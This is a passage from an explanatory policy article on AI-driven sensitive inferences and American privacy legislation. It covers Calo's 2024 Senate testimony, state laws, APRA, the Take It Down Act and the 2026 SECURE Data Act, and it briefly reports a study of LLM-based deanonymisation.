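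Re-identification goes further and puts a name to an anonymous account. A few inferred attributes can narrow the search a great deal. Staab and colleagues cite older research finding that location, sex and date of birth uniquely identify about half of the American population. In *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Simon Lermen, Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2026) removed directly identifying details from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, then gave the profiles to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named about two-thirds of the users, and roughly nine in ten of the names it offered were right. The researchers knew the true identities because these users had linked their accounts to their professional profiles, so people who are trying to hide would presumably be harder to find.

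None of these experiments shows how often companies do this, or whether it is profitable. A company may have much richer data than a few Reddit comments, but legal risk may deter it, and it can often sell just as much by knowing what someone bought last week. The best evidence on commercial practice comes from enforcement cases. Cantwell told the hearing about an FTC case against a developer that tracked people's locations through a grocery-list app and sorted them into groups such as "parents of preschoolers." In December 2024 the FTC accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of selling inferences about people's medical decisions, religion and politics, drawn from where their phones had been. So there is a market for sensitive inferences, but it is much less clear how accurate they are.

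### Treating inference as collection

In his written testimony, Calo proposed that Congress define sensitive information to include what companies infer, so that inferring it would carry the same obligations as collecting it. For example, a company that needs consent to ask a woman whether she is pregnant would also need consent to infer the answer.

Senator Amy Klobuchar asked Calo how data minimization could help. He said it would limit the amount of data available and its uses, but that "the most effective tool" was to count sensitive inferences as sensitive information. That ranking is sensible for this problem because a grocery store can justify keeping records of what people buy, so even a strict limit on collection could leave it with enough data to guess that a customer is pregnant.

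Some laws already cover inferences, but in quite different ways.

| Law | How it covers inferences | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Personal information includes "inferences drawn" from other data to create a profile | When a company builds a profile of a consumer |
| Washington My Health My Data Act | To "collect" health data includes to "infer" or "derive" it | When a company uses other data to link someone to a health condition |
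| EU data protection law, as interpreted in case C-184/20 | Strict rules cover data that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly | When someone could deduce the trait from the data |

Washington's act is closest to what Calo asked for. It requires a company to get consent before inferring a health condition, unless the inference is necessary for something the consumer requested. The state attorney general's guidance uses a retailer's "pregnancy prediction score" as an example of protected data. But the act covers only health, so it doesn't protect against inferences about someone's religion or debts.

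California's law covers more subjects but requires less. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers who ask to see their data are entitled to the inferences a company has made about them. However, the law's right to deletion applies to information collected *from* the consumer, so it does not clearly cover those inferences. Calo wanted to abolish this distinction between inferring and collecting.

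The European ruling, also from 2022, goes furthest. Lithuania published officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The EU's highest court held that the law's strict rules for sensitive data applied because a partner's name could indirectly disclose a person's sexual orientation, even if no one had made that deduction. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court added that these rules apply whether or not the information revealed is correct. They would therefore cover the 119 healthy mothers in the invented example.

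### Public health, and whether everything becomes sensitive

At the hearing, Reed objected to what he called "blanket no inferences." He told Senator J. D. Vance that officials in Ohio need to know who lacks good food, internet access or telemedicine, and need AI to infer how this affects people's health. He wanted Congress to concentrate on real harms instead.

Calo had asked for duties, not a ban. On the podcast he said that his sister, who has survived breast cancer, had urged him before the hearing not to restrict AI that could catch the disease earlier, and that he agreed. He did not object to sensitive inferences that people understand and that benefit them. Reed still has a point, because a duty can work like a ban. If health officials had to get consent from every resident before estimating who was at risk, they would probably give up. The usual solution is an exemption, and Washington's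 act exempts government agencies and supervised research in the public interest. Much public health work also needs only the rate of a problem in each area, which does not require predictions about named people.

Harmful inferences will be harder to separate from useful ones in other cases. Ohm (2021), in *How to Regulate Harmful Inferences*, praised Solow-Niederman's article but noted that inference can be a form of science as well as a source of harm, and that she had left some of the hard questions about separating the two for later work. For example, a drugstore that guesses which customers have diabetes might send them useful reminders or sell the list.

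Daniel Solove, another law professor, makes a more fundamental objection in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024). He argues that the idea of sensitive data is a mistake. If data counts as sensitive whenever it allows a sensitive inference, then with modern analytics nearly all personal data is sensitive, and the category no longer separates anything. He would have the law look at the harm and risk of using data instead. In *autonomy v autonomy in information* (2024), Aggarwal similarly favors regulating harmful uses over regulating inference itself, so that people don't lose the benefits of helpful inferences.

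Solove's argument is strong against the European rule, because almost any shopping basket could reveal something about someone's health and so might need special protection. It is weaker against Calo's proposal, which applies when a company actually makes the inference. A store could keep its records of lotion sales under the ordinary rules and take on extra duties only if it used them to work out who was pregnant.

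But that version has a loophole. Pole's model predicted pregnancy because pregnancy predicts sales. A newer model could directly predict which shoppers will want diapers in six months. The coupons would go to much the same women, but the company's files would never mention pregnancy. The company could then argue that it had inferred nothing about anyone's health. Under a law aimed at harmful uses, that argument would not need to be settled, but someone would have to decide whether sending a well-timed diaper coupon is harmful.

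In his written testimony, Calo asked for both the broader definition and rules against misuse of data, so Congress would not have to choose between his approach and Solove's. Many companies label their customers, as the "parents of preschoolers" case shows, so the definition would let a regulator check those labels before anyone was hurt. The misuse rules would be needed for companies that learn to work without labels.

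## The case for a federal privacy law, from 2024 to 2026

Calo asked Congress for a privacy law with three parts, roughly one for each harm he had described. Data minimization would reduce what companies collect and keep. A wider definition of covered data would include sensitive inferences. Rules against misuse would limit what companies could do to customers with the data they had. Calo said least about misuse and offered no draft language for any of the three.

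Calo also wanted Congress to understand technology better, so he asked it to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, a staff of experts that had advised its members. The office opened in 1974 and closed in 1995, after a new Republican majority defunded it, but Congress never repealed the law that created it. He also asked for adequate funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. Both bodies mainly give advice, like the robotics commission he had proposed ten years earlier.

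### How minimization would limit training data

A streaming service has to know which film a customer rented so that it can bill her. A strict minimization rule would let it collect that fact, but the service would need a reason to keep it for ten years or to train an AI model on it. Renting out a film doesn't require training a model, so the service would need the customer's consent or an exception in the statute. These limits would weaken the incentive to store everything.

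Kak gave the hearing a real example of this, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's record. Brazil's data protection regulator had just banned Meta from training AI on its users' data. About two months later, the regulator lifted the ban and allowed Meta to use the data, after the company agreed to tell users about the training and make it easier for them to object.

Minimization does less to limit scraping. The American Privacy Rights Act (APRA), the bill Cantwell was promoting, exempted publicly available information, so a company could still have copied much of the public internet. Minimization would also do little against some of the harms senators raised. Cantwell asked how a privacy law could prevent deepfake scams, and Calo replied that it could help keep consumer data from being "repurposed for nefarious ends." But a scammer with a voice-cloning tool can impersonate somebody's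 grandson using only a short recording, which the grandson may have posted himself.

Reed objected that people often discover what data is good for only after they have collected it, and that AI is useful partly because it finds things nobody was looking for. He thought APRA had the rule backwards, since it banned all processing except for listed purposes. He wanted Congress to permit processing in general and ban the kinds likely to cause concrete harm, judged by what consumers would reasonably expect in the context. A harmless new use would have to wait for consent or an amendment under APRA, while Reed's approach would let a harmful one go ahead until someone showed that it fell under a ban.

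### Fat and arsenic

Senator John Hickenlooper asked why a law should both limit collection and let people delete their data. Calo compared privacy to milk. Shoppers choose how much fat they want, but the government does not let them choose how much arsenic. He thought people should control their data, and that a company should ask before using it in a new context, such as setting an insurance premium. But because people have no time to police the market, he thought the law also needed limits that apply whatever they agree to.

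Kak and Tiwari both told senators that consent alone had failed. Calo compared data practices to fat and arsenic but did not list which practices belong in each category. Toxicologists can measure how much arsenic is dangerous, and hardly anyone wants more of it. But targeted advertising annoys some people and suits others, so Congress would have to decide which category it belongs in.

### What Calo told Wicker about state laws

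In his written statement, Calo praised the privacy laws of Illinois, California and Washington as models for Congress, and said that expecting companies to comply with a patchwork of state laws was "unrealistic and wasteful." Senator Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, read that phrase back to him and asked whether the patchwork would start again if Congress passed a national law but let California go further.

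Calo answered that "in a perfect world" Congress would set a floor and states could raise it for their own residents, but that "in this particular context" it was very difficult to run large global systems differently depending on the user's state. Wicker turned to Reed, who agreed that a floor would bring back the patchwork of state laws. Cantwell summed up Calo's testimony as support for "Federal preemption." Calo had not used that word, and she called on another senator before he spoke again.

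Her summary is a fair guess at what his answer implied, but he had said only that he preferred a floor and saw a practical difficulty with it. He had not said that Congress should override stronger state laws. In 2020 he had written that whether a federal law improved on the states' approach would depend partly on how strong it was. Nobody at the hearing asked him whether he would accept a weak federal law that overrode California's.

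The practical difficulty is also smaller than he suggested. A company does not have to run 50 versions of its service if it can follow the strictest law everywhere. Microsoft did something like this in 2019, when it promised to extend the core rights in California's new privacy law to all its American customers. This approach fails when two states' rules conflict, and it can be expensive, but a company that complains about a patchwork of state laws may be objecting to the strictest law rather than to the differences between them.

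Calo's other argument for federal action was that state privacy laws do nothing for the millions of people whose states have not passed one. This is a good reason to set a national minimum, which would fully address his concern.

### Small firms and lawsuits

Senator Peter Welch asked how to protect privacy without requiring a florist to become an IT expert. Calo favored a tiered system, with far more detailed rules for Google, Meta and Amazon than for small businesses. He also wanted the government to explain its expectations, as the FTC had once done by touring the country's technology centers to teach start-ups about data security. His Tech Policy Lab hosted the tour's Seattle event.

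APRA instead exempted many small businesses, and Reed, who represented small businesses, called this a "nonstarter." The bill would override state laws "covered by" the federal one, so a firm outside the federal law might still have to follow 19 state laws, while Google would follow only the federal one. To keep the exemption, a firm also had to avoid selling customers' data, and Reed warned that some might start selling it to come under the federal law. Calo's tiers would avoid this problem by keeping the florist under the federal law with lighter duties.

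Senator Jerry Moran quoted an estimate that compliance could cost businesses $239 billion a year if Congress did not act. He did not say who made the estimate or how much of that cost a federal law would save, and a federal law would have its own compliance costs.

Reed also worried about lawsuits by individuals. A lawyer might demand $50,000 from a small firm that would have to spend $150,000 to fight the claim. American defendants usually pay their own legal costs even when they win, so the firm would save $100,000 by settling, even if it was certain to win. Reed still expected that a bipartisan bill would have to allow some private suits, and he asked for safeguards against abuse. Calo had supported such suits in 2020 but did not raise them in his 2024 statement.

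### Cruz's case against APRA

Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's senior Republican, also wanted a national privacy standard. He opposed APRA because he thought it gave the FTC too much power and that its civil rights provisions would let officials police speech through rules on algorithms. In June, House Republicans removed the April draft's sections on civil rights and automated decisions, and the later House version published by U.S. Congress omits them. By the time of the hearing, Cruz's objection to the civil rights provisions applied only to the earlier draft.

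Cruz also argued that regulation protects large companies and slows growth. He said the American and EU economies were about the same size in 1993, and that the American economy was now nearly 50 percent larger. This comparison is weak evidence that privacy law slows growth, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect only in 2018.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) offers better evidence for his position. In it, the economist Rebecca Janssen and three colleagues estimated that the regulation led about a third of the apps in Google's store to leave, and that the rate of new apps fell by half. The study makes it hard to agree with Calo, who said of the fear that privacy rules hamper innovation that "the opposite is true," although some of the lost apps may have had little value and APRA was not a copy of the GDPR.

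### Does privacy law build trust?

In 2024, Calo repeated his old argument that privacy rules help new technology by building trust, and supported it with three pieces of evidence.

Calo's first example was email, which he wrote that spam had threatened to make unusable until Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in 2003. But security firms still classed most email as spam at the end of that decade, and inboxes stayed usable largely because filters improved. The act is also an awkward precedent for supporters of strong state laws, because it overrode most of a stricter California law just before that law was due to take effect. The California law would have required consent before sending commercial email.

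The second was a 2023 Pew Research Center survey. Calo said that 81 percent of Americans assume companies will use AI in ways they are not comfortable with. The figure covers only adults who had heard of AI, and the question was about companies using AI with people's personal information. In the same group, 62 percent expected companies to use that information to make life easier. Unease about privacy does not always keep people from using a product, as the popularity of Pokémon GO had shown. Tiwari told senators that people choose Firefox for its privacy. That is probably true of many Firefox users, but they made up only around 3 percent of the world's web users in 2024.

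The third was Europe. Calo said the EU "refuses to certify America as adequate on privacy" and does not let consumer data flow freely across the Atlantic. A year and a day before he testified, the European Commission had adopted the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. It treats privacy protection as adequate at American companies that sign up to a set of principles, so personal data can flow to them without further safeguards. Calo was right that the EU had not approved the country as a whole, but he did not mention the framework, which covered much of the trade he was talking about.

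A consumer privacy law would not remove the main legal threat to that arrangement either. The EU's highest court struck down two earlier agreements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because American intelligence agencies could access Europeans' data and Europeans had no proper remedy. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the new framework on similar grounds. The EU's General Court rejected his case in September 2025, leaving the framework in force, and he appealed the next month. The court had judged the framework as it stood in 2023, before President Trump removed the Democratic members of the board that oversees the intelligence agencies' privacy practices.

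### The end of APRA and the Take It Down Act

Two weeks before Calo testified, the House Energy and Commerce Committee canceled a vote on APRA minutes before the session was due to start, because Republican leaders opposed the bill. It expired with that Congress in January 2025. McMorris Rodgers retired, and Cruz replaced Cantwell as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee.

Congress did pass a narrower bill, the Take It Down Act, which Cruz wrote with Klobuchar. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them. When Cruz asked Calo for his view after the hearing, Calo backed the policy and suggested three changes. Trump signed the act in May 2025.

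| Calo's suggestion | The enacted law |
|---|---|
| Cover websites that also create and curate content | Partly: it covers sites that regularly publish or curate such images, but exempts many sites whose content is mainly their own |
| Deter complaints made in bad faith | Partly: the person complaining must state a good-faith belief that the image is non-consensual, but the act sets no specific penalty for a false complaint |
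| Require removal in a reasonable time instead of 48 hours | No: the 48-hour limit remains |

The last two matter most together, because a platform that has two days to decide and faces little risk for wrongly removing something will tend to remove whatever people complain about. That helps victims, but it also helps anyone who wants a lawful picture taken down.

### The SECURE Data Act

House Republicans began again in February 2025, when Brett Guthrie, the new chair of Energy and Commerce, set up a privacy working group. Its work led to the bill that Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act*, call the first major attempt at comprehensive privacy rules in the new Congress. Representative John Joyce of Pennsylvania introduced it on April 21, 2026. (A Senate bill from the month before, the U.S. Senate's *Consumer Data Privacy and Security Act of 2026* (2026), has the same title as one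 Moran had promoted at the 2024 hearing.)

The texts of APRA and the SECURE Data Act differ on most of what Calo asked for.

| | APRA (2024) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimization | Data necessary for a service the customer requests, or for a purpose listed in the bill | Data reasonably necessary for the purposes a company discloses |
| Inferences | Sensitive data includes data a company uses to identify a sensitive trait | Sensitive data includes data "revealing" certain traits |
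| Misuse | The April draft banned discriminatory uses of data and let people opt out of major automated decisions; the House dropped both in June | People can opt out of targeted ads, data sales and major decisions made with no human involvement |
| State privacy laws | Overrides most, with listed exceptions | Overrides them |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Yes, for many violations | No |

The most important difference is on minimization. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026) limits collection to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for each purpose "as disclosed to the consumer." The streaming service could write in its privacy notice that it uses rental histories to train AI, and then collect whatever the training reasonably required. It would need consent to use old data for a new purpose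 incompatible with what it had disclosed, which would protect existing customers, but it would still choose the purposes. The minimization clause also covers only collection, while Calo had wanted limits on what companies keep.

Advocates had already made this criticism of similar state laws. EPIC's *State Data Privacy Act* (2024), which proposed a stronger model bill, argued that rules built on privacy-policy disclosures let businesses keep collecting whatever they want. Stepanovich had represented EPIC in 2013, and its deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, testified on the SECURE Data Act.

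The bill may partly achieve what Calo proposed on inferences. It requires companies to get consent before processing sensitive data, which includes data revealing religious belief or racial origin, according to Maynard Nexsen's *The SECURE Data Act*. A label such as "probably Catholic" would arguably reveal a belief, even if the company had guessed it. The bill's right to delete data "obtained about" a consumer also looks broader than California's, which covers data collected from the consumer. However, a company can refuse to show people their data if doing so would reveal a trade secret, and it might well claim this about a score from its own model.

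The U.S. House of Representatives' *SECURE Data Act* (2026) would do little to stop companies from setting different prices for different people. It forbids charging people more for using their privacy rights, but its rules for companies contain no general ban on using personal data to work out what someone will pay. People can opt out of profiling only when a decision has a "legal or similarly significant effect" and no human takes part in it. The price of a film probably would not have such an effect, and a company could avoid the opt-out by having an employee review the decisions.

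The SECURE Data Act would also leave out most small firms. It applies to companies that handle the data of more than 200,000 people a year and have revenue of at least $25 million, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *U.S. House Committee Releases SECURE Data Act to Establish New Federal Privacy* (2026). It also covers companies that handle the data of 100,000 people and earn at least a quarter of their revenue by selling it. If states could still regulate companies below those thresholds, Reed's complaint about APRA would apply to this bill too.

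The argument at a House subcommittee hearing on June 3, 2026, was much the same as in 2024, though there were now 22 state laws instead of 19. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reported that Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce said small businesses were struggling with the differences between these laws. Guthrie said America was competing with China to innovate rather than with Europe to regulate. Opponents called the bill a weak framework that favored companies over consumers, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*.

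Democrats want a federal minimum standard that states can exceed, and a right for individuals to sue. The bill instead leaves enforcement to the FTC and state attorneys general, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP*. Some state officials also object. Hawaii's Office of Consumer Protection said the bill would stop the state's legislature from passing stronger laws as new technologies appear, according to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act saying it would limit state from enacting* (2026). Calo took a similar view of drones in 2013.

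The bill had 11 sponsors by late August, all Republicans, and LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists no action on it after the House sent it to committee the day it was introduced. The committee does not appear to have voted on it by early December. The bill will expire, as APRA did, if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.
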